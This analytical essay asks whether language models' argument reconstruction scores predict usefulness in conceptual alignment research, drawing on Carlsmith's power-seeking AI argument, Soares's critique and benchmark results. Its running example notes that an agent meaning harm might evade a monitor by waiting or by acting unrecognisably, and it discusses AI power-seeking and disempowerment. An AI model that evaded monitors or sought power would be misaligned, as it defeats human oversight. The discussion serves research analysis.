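# Whether argument reconstruction scores predict usefulness in conceptual alignment research

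## Argument reconstruction, conceptual alignment research and what it means for one to predict the other

Argument reconstruction is the rewriting of an informal argument as an explicit list of premises and a conclusion, including the premises that the writer relied on without stating them. Philosophy students do it as an exercise, and researchers now set it to AI models as a test. Here is an invented argument of the kind that comes up when a company decides how far to trust an AI system:

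> For six months a monitor has read every action our coding agent took and has flagged none as harmful. An agent that isn't trying to do harm can safely have access to the servers where we train our next model. So we can safely give this agent access.

A reconstruction of it could look like this:

1. Over six months, the monitor read every action the agent took. (stated)
2. The monitor flagged none of those actions as harmful. (stated)
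3. If the agent were trying to do harm, the monitor would have flagged at least one of its actions in that time. (implicit)
4. An agent that is not trying to do harm can safely have access to the training servers. (stated)
5. Therefore, this agent can safely have access to the training servers. (conclusion)

Premise 3 appears nowhere in the original, but the argument needs it to connect the monitor's record (premises 1 and 2) to what the agent is trying to do (premise 4). It is also the premise a sceptic would challenge, since an agent that meant harm might wait for a better opportunity or act in ways the monitor cannot recognise.

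A claim like this, which the argument needs but the text does not state, is an implicit premise. Such premises are common. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, opinion pages and AI-written texts, and had an automatic system reconstruct them. The average argument was about 270 words long and had roughly eight premises in its reconstruction, about 41% of them implicit. That share depends on how the system reconstructs arguments as well as on the texts, because a paragraph has no fixed number of unstated premises. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) describes a program that prompts a language model for the missing premises of each inference, and warns that this can also produce trivial or self-evident statements that someone then has to filter out.

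Ryu and colleagues want a reconstruction to be valid, meaning that the premises together imply the conclusion, and faithful, meaning that it keeps the content and intent of the original without adding or distorting anything. Validity alone is easy to achieve. A standard device in informal logic is to add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which makes almost any argument valid. If that premise replaced premise 3 above, the argument would still be valid, but it would no longer state the claim about the monitor, which is the claim worth examining.

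Critical thinking textbooks usually teach students to identify an argument, then reconstruct it, then evaluate it. The list above covers only reconstruction, so it includes premise 3 without a verdict on whether premise 3 is true. Whether a model that reconstructs arguments well will also evaluate them well is an open question, and it matters most in fields where evaluation is hard to score.

### Conceptual alignment research

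AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend them to pursue. Much of this work is experimental, but some of it proceeds mainly by argument and is usually called conceptual alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a crisp metric improved. In "normal science", which he takes to include mathematics, they check whether the experiment was sound, the hypothesis fits the data, or the proof is right. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so evaluators have to rely on thinking and arguing about it.

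Empirical alignment research is mostly normal science. For example, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned in other ways too, and anyone who doubts this can rerun the experiment. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual work include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about alignment at all, analyses of how a trained system might develop its own goals, attempts to formalise the concept of an agent, and methods of supervising AIs that were proposed before anyone could try them.

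Carlsmith classifies research by how it can be evaluated, not by the thinking that goes into it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and mathematics. A question can also become easier to test over time. Deceptive AI was once a matter for argument only, but researchers can now run experiments on parts of it. The monitor argument can be partly tested, since a team can plant harmful actions in a log and count how many the monitor catches. But before the agent gets its access, the team still has to judge how far the result carries over to an agent that may know about the monitor and may be cleverer than whoever planted the actions.

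Carlsmith thinks conceptual work is harder to evaluate because it lacks the contact with data and formal checking that the sciences use to catch errors. As evidence, Carlsmith points to the history of philosophy, futurism and political debate, where disagreement persists in a way it mostly does not in physics and biology. The comparison is fairly loose, and Carlsmith qualifies it by noting that analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are good or novel, even when they disagree about the answers. Carlsmith already found frontier models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, but worries that a person who receives their output may have no good way to tell strong work from work that merely reads well.

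Carlsmith reports that some people in the field think conceptual research is the only kind of alignment research that matters, while others think it is close to irrelevant. Carlsmith thinks the full path to safe superintelligence will require a good deal of it, but that building an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best humans may not require major conceptual advances first. Anyone who thinks conceptual research is close to irrelevant has little reason to care whether argument reconstruction scores predict usefulness in it.

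*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) defines conceptual questions in much the same way, as questions with no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. It claims that arguments about such questions are easier to evaluate than the answers themselves. For example, nobody can say for certain whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but utilitarians and their critics can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of utility is nearly irrelevant if the theory's defender has restricted it to finite cases. The paper concedes that the claim is hard to justify theoretically. It bases the claim on the observation that few big philosophical debates have ever been settled, while both sides often agree on which arguments are important. If the claim is right, tests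 of argument handling have something to measure even where nobody knows the answer.

### The case for a proxy

A proxy is a task people use to estimate an ability that is hard to measure directly. Alignment research needs one because people plan to hand a growing share of the work to AI.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the correct answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone is not a great obstacle, since people easily recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Two of its examples are deciding how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about the alignment of a more advanced one,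 and combining many pieces of safety evidence that may share a hidden mistake.

They argue that human approval on such tasks does not show that the work is correct. Training on approval adds to the problem, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Later experiments corrected physicists' long-held belief in the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone noticed the mistake. That leaves developers with two options. They can improve the supervision itself, for instance by breaking a task into parts that people can check, or they can train models on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the second option requires predicting how far the skill will carry over, because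 nobody can directly evaluate performance on the harder tasks. Argument reconstruction is a candidate for the easier task, but it is uncertain whether skill at it carries over to conceptual alignment research.

The same need appears in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which discusses the point at which people let AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors and of making strategic decisions. It mostly sets aside the possibility that the AIs are deliberately deceiving their testers. Even without such deception, someone would have to establish beforehand that the AIs are competent at messy conceptual work, and testing this directly is slow. For some projects that would take people years, checking the result would also take years, or at least many months. Redwood Research therefore suggests using quick tests in the style of an exam or an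 interview for day-to-day iteration, with a slower, more thorough evaluation from time to time.

It attaches conditions to this that also apply to claims about reconstruction. A cheap test may show whether a change to a model improved an ability, yet give little idea of the ability's absolute level. Redwood compares this to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam whose scores do not translate into any particular quality of chatbot. A proxy can also stop working once developers optimise against it for long enough. So "reconstruction scores predict usefulness" could mean that the scores put models in the right order, that a given score guarantees a given level of help, or that training a model to reconstruct better will make it more helpful. The first could be true even if the other two are false.

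Proxies also save a lot of expert time. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one objection to a short text, so the 1,458 ratings in their dataset would take some 120 hours at the low end. Experts also often disagree. Researchers at Anthropic who test how well models judge research proposals use human judgement as their ground truth, so they concentrate on cases where the humans agree. A reconstruction is easier to grade because the text limits what can appear among the stated premises, and software can check whether the conclusion follows.

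### What the score would have to predict

The idea of listing concrete research tasks and asking whether AI could do them goes back at least to 2022. That year Ought, which was then developing the AI research assistant Elicit, offered $200 to $2,000 for each alignment research task it accepted into a dataset. It wanted to make progress on a dispute about whether AI could safely help with alignment. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers, expected early AI systems to be a major help, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, thought any system able to do the important part of the work would already be dangerous. Ought suspected that the two camps might have different tasks in mind.

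One submission, *Task: Spotting hidden errors and implications in past writings on alignment*, is close to argument reconstruction. The input is a passage of alignment reasoning, and the output is a shaky inference, a questionable assumption or an implication that the writer missed. One example passage is a warning against "inner alignment failures", in which a trained system ends up with goals other than the ones it was trained for. The passage uses humans as an example, because they use contraception although evolution selected them for reproduction. According to the model answer, if human values came from such a failure, then preventing these failures in AI means preventing the kind of process that produced human values.

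That is a good catch, but a faithful reconstruction of the passage would leave it out. The observation follows from what the writer said, but the writer's argument does not depend on it. A model could therefore score perfectly on the reconstruction without making the observation that the researcher would have wanted.

The submitter expected the task to be very hard for the language models of 2022, but much easier than making original progress on the core of alignment. The submitter also thought that one real discovery would justify going through thousands of false positives. That may be right, but at five minutes each, a person would need about 83 hours to review a thousand of them.

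There are at least three abilities that a reconstruction score might predict, and the monitor argument has room for each of them:

- *Finding a flawed crux.* A crux is a premise on which a reader's acceptance of the conclusion turns. For many readers that would be premise 3, and the flaw is that a patient or inventive agent could leave a clean record.
- *Judging the weakest premise*, the one least likely to be true. This need not be the crux. Someone might pick premise 4, since an agent with no bad intentions can still delete the wrong directory, and yet not mind much if the servers have good backups.
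- *Producing a new idea*, such as a way to estimate what the monitor misses when nobody knows what a clever agent would try.

Usefulness is different from these three abilities. Ought gave it a workable definition by including a task in its dataset only if automated outputs about as good as the examples would substantially help an alignment researcher in the situation described. By that standard, a model can have all three abilities and still be of little use, because the researcher already knew about the flaw or because the correct objection appears late in a long response that takes an afternoon to check, while a model with none of them might save the same researcher an hour by condensing a transcript into notes. Such help is limited, though. Ought noted that if 70% of alignment work is easy enough to automate and 30% is not, the 30% remains the bottleneck. The three abilities matter because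 help with conceptual alignment research is valuable mostly when it is help with the hard part, but they are only indirectly related to usefulness.

### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists developed terms for this sort of problem when they began testing traits that can't be observed directly, and AI researchers have borrowed them. One of these terms is "validity", which here means a property of tests and is unrelated to the logical validity of arguments.

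*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The written theory test for learner drivers has it if the marks mostly reflect knowledge of the rules of the road rather than skill at untangling badly worded questions. *Criterion validity* is the degree to which scores track an outcome that people care about, called the criterion. For the theory test, the criterion might be collisions, and the test would have criterion validity if learners with higher marks went on to have fewer. A test that measures knowledge of the rules very well can still lack criterion validity if knowing the rules has little to do with driving safely. *Discriminant validity* is the degree to which a test is distinct from tests of other abilities. The theory test would lack it if an ordinary reading test put learners in the same order, and an insurer could then use either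 one.

Whether reconstruction scores predict usefulness in conceptual alignment research is a question of criterion validity, with that usefulness as the criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also lists content validity, which a test lacks if it covers only the easily measured part of an ability. This is a reasonable concern about reconstruction tests, which stop before the test-taker evaluates the argument.

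Benchmark makers often neglect all this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers gave credit even when authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

The most likely problem is discriminant validity, because models with greater general ability tend to score higher on most tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed as closely as those with the same label. In some cases, tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than tests that shared a subject. The accuracy score from BBQ,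 a widely used test of social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks.

Reconstruction scores could easily correlate with usefulness only because stronger models do better at both. If someone tested twenty models, from weak to strong, and alignment researchers found the high scorers most helpful, a mathematics exam might have produced the same pattern. A more informative test would compare models of similar general ability that differ in how well they reconstruct arguments. If researchers get more help from the better reconstructors in that group, the reconstruction test measures something relevant that a mathematics exam doesn't.

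## What reconstruction shares with finding cruxes, weak premises and new ideas

Skill at reconstruction can predict skill at finding cruxes, weak premises and new ideas only if the tasks involve some of the same work, or if something else, such as general ability, affects performance on all of them. The shared work is easiest to see in a real argument, such as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith wrote out his own premises, gave each a probability, and later answered critics in public.

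The argument is about existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These are the premises for the period up to 2070, shortened and named for reference, with Carlsmith's original probabilities.

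1. *Feasibility*: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. (65%)
2. *Incentives*: there will be strong incentives to build them. (80%)
3. *Difficulty*: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
4. *Damage*: some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous harm, say more than $1 trillion worth. (65%)
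5. *Disempowerment*: some of this power-seeking will go as far as permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. (40%)
6. *Catastrophe*: this will be an existential catastrophe. (95%)

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the calculations below use the original numbers.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40% for disempowerment therefore applies only to a world in which APS systems exist, safe ones are much harder to build, and unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. It is not Carlsmith's overall estimate of the chance that AI disempowers humanity. The chance that the first five premises all come true is only 5.4%. Multiplying the six numbers makes sense only because they are conditional, so a reconstruction that listed six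 unconditional claims would be unfaithful even if it got every claim right.

### Five steps and the tasks that need them

A reader needs some combination of five steps to do anything with this argument, from writing out its premises to improving on it.

| Step | Reconstruction | Judging the weakest premise | Finding a flawed crux | Producing a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the text | yes | yes | yes | usually |
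| Supply missing premises | yes | yes | yes | sometimes |
| Estimate how likely each premise is to be true | no | yes, for all of them | yes, at least for the crux | sometimes |
| Estimate how much the conclusion depends on each premise | in part | no | yes | sometimes |
| Propose something that is not in the text | no | no | no | yes |

The first two steps take more than careful reading. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes what it takes to identify an unstated premise. The reader has to divide the text into claims and work out how they fit together, then draw on common sense, background knowledge and a sense of what the writer is doing with the words, such as whether a question is rhetorical. Readers can legitimately differ at each point. Reconstructing an argument therefore already requires some of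 the knowledge that a critic needs.

The fourth step overlaps with reconstruction as well. To notice that a premise is missing, a reader has to ask whether the conclusion would follow without it. If someone deleted the disempowerment premise from Carlsmith's list, the argument would jump from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of humanity's future, and a competent reconstructor would see the gap. This is a test of dependence, but an all-or-nothing one. A critic needs to know how much the conclusion depends on a premise, which is the difference between two probabilities:

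dependence on a premise = P(conclusion, if the premise is true) − P(conclusion, if the premise is false)

Carlsmith points out that the conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, which the list as written doesn't allow for. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two to the total for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. That figure depends on how people are likely to behave, so wording the argument more carefully wouldn't produce it.

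The same goes for the probabilities of the premises. Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't discuss. A perfect reconstruction of the report would therefore include the feasibility premise but not the grounds for giving it 65%. Carlsmith's later essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* lists abilities that philosophy draws on, including logic, the analytic reasoning found in law, the calibration of good forecasters and the creativity of good scientists and artists. Reconstruction exercises logic and analytic reasoning. Assigning a probability to a premise takes calibration, and proposing something new takes creativity, and there is no obvious reason why a model that reconstructs arguments well should have much of either.

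### The weakest premise and the crux

In an argument of this form, the weakest premise is simply the one with the lowest probability. For Carlsmith that is a tie between difficulty and disempowerment, both at 40%. The crux between two readers, A and B, is the premise with the largest value of

|ln p_A − ln p_B|

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the two readers give to that premise. The formula uses logarithms because the premises multiply. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the gap between two readers' conclusions splits exactly into one contribution per premise. Ordinary subtraction would be misleading. Two readers at 90% and 80% are ten points apart, and so are two readers at 20% and 10%, but the first difference changes the conclusion by an eighth and the second doubles it.

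Suppose a second reader agrees with Carlsmith about most things but is hopeful about what AI systems would do with the world if they took it over. Carlsmith considers reasons for this hope, for instance that the systems' objectives might converge on good ones, or that the systems might be conscious and live well.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Second reader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 70% | 0.07 |
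| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Difficulty | 40% | 35% | 0.13 |
| Damage | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 0.64 |
| All six together | 5.1% | 2.5% | 0.70 |

(The gaps add up to 0.70 once the one for feasibility is subtracted, because there the second reader is the more worried of the two.)

The second reader's weakest premise is difficulty, which is also joint lowest for Carlsmith. Asking a model for the weakest premise would therefore direct them to difficulty, but they nearly agree on it and would gain little by arguing about it. Their crux is catastrophe, which is Carlsmith's strongest premise and one he says he hasn't thought about very much. If he persuaded the second reader to adopt his 95%, that reader's total would rise from 2.5% to 4.8%, and the disagreement would almost disappear.

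Cruxes and weak premises are harder to tell apart when there is only one reader. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asks models to propose questions that bear on a forecast and scores each question by its value of information, meaning how much its answer would reduce uncertainty about the outcome on average. If each premise in Carlsmith's argument is treated as a question with an independent answer, his probabilities give about 0.07 bits for each of the two 40% premises and 0.004 bits for the catastrophe premise. For a single reader, the most informative premise is always the weakest one if the conclusion fails whenever any premise fails. The most informative premise may not be the weakest when the conclusion can hold without one of the premises, or when there is a second reader.

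Many accounts of cruxes start from two parties, whereas a reconstruction test supplies only one argument. *Double Crux* (Duncan Sabien, 2017) describes a technique for resolving disagreements in which two parties who dispute a claim A look for a claim B such that both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines a crux as a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion drawn from the mismatch between two arguments.

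Reconstructing arguments still leaves considerable work to find the cruxes, as *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) shows. The study used language models to reconstruct arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Finding the disagreements took a separate series of steps. The models compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs, looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition, and then identified which disagreements would be resolved if another were settled. The rest were the "root" disagreements. For example, one root disagreement between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy was whether AI capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four other disagreements followed from it.

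Their figures also suggest that speakers often state cruxes openly. In the debate on existential risk, forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root disagreements, and in the podcast arguments as a whole speakers stated about 95% of their forecasts. Skill at supplying implicit premises would therefore not help much in finding the forecasts. It would help more with claims about cause and effect, which made up 40.1% of the root disagreements and which speakers left unstated about a third of the time. Models made all these classifications. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 reconstructions and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the disagreements.

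Models have trouble foreseeing even their own cruxes. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games several times each and recorded the factual questions on which the forecasts took different sides. Beforehand, the models had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts and named the questions they expected to matter. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled between them at random. Extracting cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but typically missed many. Although basketball is very different from alignment research and a forecast is not quite an argument, the limitation probably carries over, because a single text shows what its writer relied on but little of what someone else would dispute.

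### An objection that isn't in the premises

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, thought Carlsmith's estimate was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. Anyone with the list of premises and both sets of numbers could use the formula above to work out that the crux between the two is disempowerment, with a gap of 0.86, just ahead of difficulty at 0.81.

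Soares's other objection is to dividing the argument into a list of steps. If someone divides an argument into n steps that must all hold, and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, the overall probability will tend towards 1 in 2^n whatever the argument is about. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares also suspects that the later probabilities should be much higher than they look, because if the first few surprising steps have already come true, whatever caused them will probably cause the rest too.

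Carlsmith anticipated part of this problem. His report warns that the total may depend too much on the number of premises, and that people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises were true. As a partial remedy, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in positive form, as an argument that humanity will be fine. Soares replies that the positive version doesn't help because it keeps the same structure, in which catastrophe requires six things to go wrong and any one of them going right is enough for survival. He thinks the real test is to write an argument in which survival requires several things at once, and then to reconcile the two arguments. In his example, surviving until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably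 uncertain might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Nothing in Carlsmith's six premises corresponds to that. A faithful reconstruction of his argument couldn't include it, because it is a different argument, meant to show that the original form favours one answer. A researcher would want this sort of contribution, since it applies to every risk estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of steps.

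After the fact, one can describe almost any objection as denying an implicit premise. Soares would be denying, roughly, that "dividing the argument into these six steps does not distort the estimate", and one could argue that a thorough reconstruction would have listed this premise. But a reader who wrote it down beforehand and saw that it was doubtful would already have had the insight, and would still have to come up with the rival argument about survival.

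Carlsmith answers the objection by saying that some arguments really do have many steps. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill is in dividing an argument "at the joints", so that the number of steps reflects how many separate things have to happen. He thinks three is close to the minimum here: advanced AI arrives, alignment turns out to be a real problem, and people fail to solve it. This is a fair reply, and Soares's formula can't refute it, because anyone who sincerely believed all six of Carlsmith's numbers would also get 5%. But Soares's own estimates partly support the objection. He put the three-step version at 77%, predicted that more steps would lower the figure, and then got 69% for six.

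The division also affects which premise is weakest. In the three-step version, Carlsmith combines damage, disempowerment and catastrophe into one premise and gives it 20%, which makes it clearly the weakest. Difficulty, which was previously tied for weakest, is at 35%. Other divisions are possible. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own claims, which are closely related but not identical, and which include a separate one about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems. Two people who reconstruct the argument carefully could therefore disagree about which premise is weakest even if they agree on the facts.

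### Whether good criticism needs a reconstruction

A simple reason to think reconstruction helps with finding weak premises is that nobody can fault a premise they haven't seen. Critics often begin by writing the argument out. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022), which lists holes in the argument for existential risk from AI, starts by outlining that argument. Carlsmith's answer to the 22.5% estimate of humanity's chance of survival is an even better example, because the flaw he found was in a premise he had to supply himself. He noticed that the estimate depends on the unstated premise that humanity cannot survive unless it has all three things, and that nobody should be certain of this. Some worlds with less than 20 years to prepare presumably turn out all right. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving without all three, and was sure to survive with them, the total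 would be 38% instead of 22.5%.

Readers also come up with good objections without writing out the argument. Soares illustrates the importance of the quality of thinking by saying that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. A commenter pointed out that one could spend 200,000 of the million hours, about 23 years, letting a six-year-old grow up and train as an engineer, and still have 800,000 left. The commenter called this a nitpick, but had identified exactly what Soares left unstated, the assumption that the six-year-olds don't grow up.

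The commenter must have seen that assumption to object to it, but did not need to list the others. So criticism requires reconstruction only in the weak sense that a critic has to understand the premise under attack. A model that goes straight to the doubtful premise could therefore be an excellent critic and still lose marks on a reconstruction test for leaving out five harmless ones.

Some doubts about an argument don't concern any particular premise. Carlsmith admits to two about his own. It feels like "a very specific way things could go", and such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong. He also discusses it mostly with people who already worry about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, found a similar attitude among expert forecasters. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics,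 nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction. The sceptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps help predict the future. Such a sceptic can reject Carlsmith's 5% after noticing only that it depends on a long chain of steps. That may well be sound judgement, but it doesn't help a researcher decide which part of the argument to work on.

It is much easier to show that reconstruction is not enough, because people can understand an argument accurately and still keep nearly all of their disagreement about it. Carlsmith and Soares worked from the same six premises, but Carlsmith arrived at 5% and Soares at 69%. Neither had misread the argument, yet they can't both be well calibrated about this. In the forecasting study, each side could summarise the other's arguments well after eight weeks, yet the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential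 catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. One of the best questions the participants found was whether independent testers will detect dangerous capabilities in AI systems by 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that it would close only about 5% of the gap.

### What the overlap predicts

If reconstruction scores measure the steps they appear to measure, they should correlate most strongly with success at finding flawed cruxes. Finding a flawed crux involves every step of reconstruction, including roughly testing whether the conclusion still follows without a given premise, and often requires judging the truth of only one claim. The correlation should be stronger when the crux is implicit than when it is stated, and stronger when the question concerns a single reader than when it requires guessing what other people would dispute. Expert-rated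 objections can test some of these predictions.

Reconstruction should be less closely related to judging which premise is weakest. That judgment requires a model to compare the probabilities of all the premises, and the text may not settle them. Reconstruction will help when the weakest premise is unstated and a careless reader would miss it. It should help very little with Carlsmith's argument, whose premises are already written out.

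Skill at reconstructing arguments should be most weakly linked to having new ideas, though evidence on idea quality is hard to get. A reconstruction may show a researcher where a new idea is needed, but a faithful one cannot contain that idea. Rewarding a model for faithfulness may even teach it to leave new ideas out.

All three predictions concern models of similar general ability, because crux-finding, like most skills, improves as models get stronger. Across the eight models that Dai and colleagues tested, the value of the questions each model proposed correlated at 0.90 with independent measures of capability. Among models of similar ability, we should expect that few poor reconstructors are good critics and that many good reconstructors are not.

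## How reconstructions are scored and what else the scores pick up

These predictions are about skill at reconstruction, but researchers can only observe scores. A score may go up because a model follows arguments better, but also because it happens to list as many premises as the scorer expects or because it read the same argument during training. How much these last two causes affect scores depends on the scoring method. Some researchers test each reconstruction's validity with logic software and use a language model to judge whether it is faithful to the original text. Others prepare a reference list of premises and count how many the model finds.

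### Checking validity and faithfulness

Ryu and colleagues call the system that reconstructed their 3,175 arguments GAAR, for "generalized automatic argument reconstruction". It checks its own work in a loop:

1. A language model looks for fallacies, because an argument with a formal fallacy should come out invalid.
2. The model writes premises and a conclusion, using its notes on fallacies and a guide to types of argument.
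3. It translates them into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "everything with property P has property Q".
4. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, tests whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. If so, the reconstruction is invalid and the model goes back to step 2. If not, the solver deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses. Arguments with formal fallacies skip this step.
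5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A model acting as judge decides whether the result is accurate (it doesn't misrepresent the text), complete (it has every premise the argument needs) and parsimonious (it has no others). If it fails on any of these, the model gets feedback and returns to step 2.

In one example, the argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being. GAAR's first attempt included the general principle that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver found this version valid and deleted a premise about the morning-after pill that the proof didn't need. But the judge rejected it as inaccurate because the principle would also apply to abstinence, which the writer clearly didn't have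 in mind. The second attempt mentioned only contraception and abortion, and it passed.

That verdict on faithfulness is sensible, but a critic might have found the rejected version more useful. Its general principle makes it easy to see an objection: forced sterilisation also prevents the development of potential human beings, and nobody thinks we should allow it because we allow contraception. The narrower premise, that the two practices in the argument are similar enough for one to justify the other, covers no other cases that a critic could test it against.

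To compare GAAR with other methods, Ryu and colleagues measured how often each method's reconstructions were valid. To measure faithfulness, they had a model compare pairs of reconstructions and recorded how often each other method beat GAAR, excluding ties. A method as faithful as GAAR would win 50% of the time.

| Method | Valid | Wins against GAAR on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one prompt | 40.8% | 26.4% |
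| Qwen3-235B with thinking, one prompt | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, one prompt | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, one prompt | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, one prompt | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with extra-high reasoning, one prompt | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR, an earlier engine made for reviews of AI papers | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR with a guide to 60 types of argument | 100% | 46.5% |
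| GAAR with a guide to four types of argument | 100% | (the yardstick) |

AAR's reconstructions were always valid but were the least faithful of all, so validity means little by itself. GAAR's own 100% validity is also less impressive than it looks, because its loop continues until the solver finds the argument valid, and in step 4 the model is even instructed to add any premise that the proof lacks. The prompted models had one attempt, and the instructions for scoring them forbade any repair. On faithfulness, GPT-5.2 with extra-high reasoning practically tied with GAAR.

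A human expert checked 209 of the translations into logic and found 207 correct. The expert also agreed with 89.5% of the faithfulness verdicts, but Ryu and colleagues don't say how many verdicts they sampled. People also tend to agree with a verdict more often when they review it than when they judge independently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the engine and judged the results, so its judgments might be biased toward its own style. There is no obvious sign of that here, since GPT-5.2 did slightly better than prompted Claude.

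The judge inside the loop and the judge of the final comparison had different instructions, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in cruxes. The first had to be charitable and prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage, while the second had to penalise premises that repair a gap in the original. In the monitor argument, the implicit premise is that a harmful agent would have been caught within six months. This premise belongs in the reconstruction if the writer assumed it, but it is an unwanted repair if the writer forgot to consider it. A model could therefore lose marks for supplying the claim a sceptic would most like to see.

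Validity and faithfulness can also rank models in nearly opposite orders, so a researcher's choice of assistant could depend on which score they use. Another comparison judged each model's faithfulness against a version of Qwen3-8B that Ryu and colleagues had trained on GAAR's output. The untrained Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, beat the trained one 64.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for GAAR and 52.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But only 25.8% of the untrained model's reconstructions were valid, compared with 100% of GAAR's and 60.8% of Claude's. Perhaps a judge that penalises repairs prefers reconstructions that leave an argument's gaps open.

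Completeness should matter most for cruxes, because a reconstruction that leaves out an implicit premise is incomplete. But removing the completeness check from the loop made little difference. The engine without it still won 47.5% of its comparisons with the full engine, whereas an engine without the faithfulness check won only 25.3%. Either the engine seldom left out anything important, or the judge seldom noticed when it did.

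The fallacy check made more difference. Without it, the engine won 26% of comparisons with the full version on arguments with formal fallacies, 33% on those with informal fallacies and 44% on those with none. Looking for flaws first therefore made the reconstructions more faithful, which is modest evidence that the two skills are connected. However, a language model had inserted the fallacies, which probably made them easier to spot than the mistakes in a careful alignment paper.

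### Matching premises to a reference list

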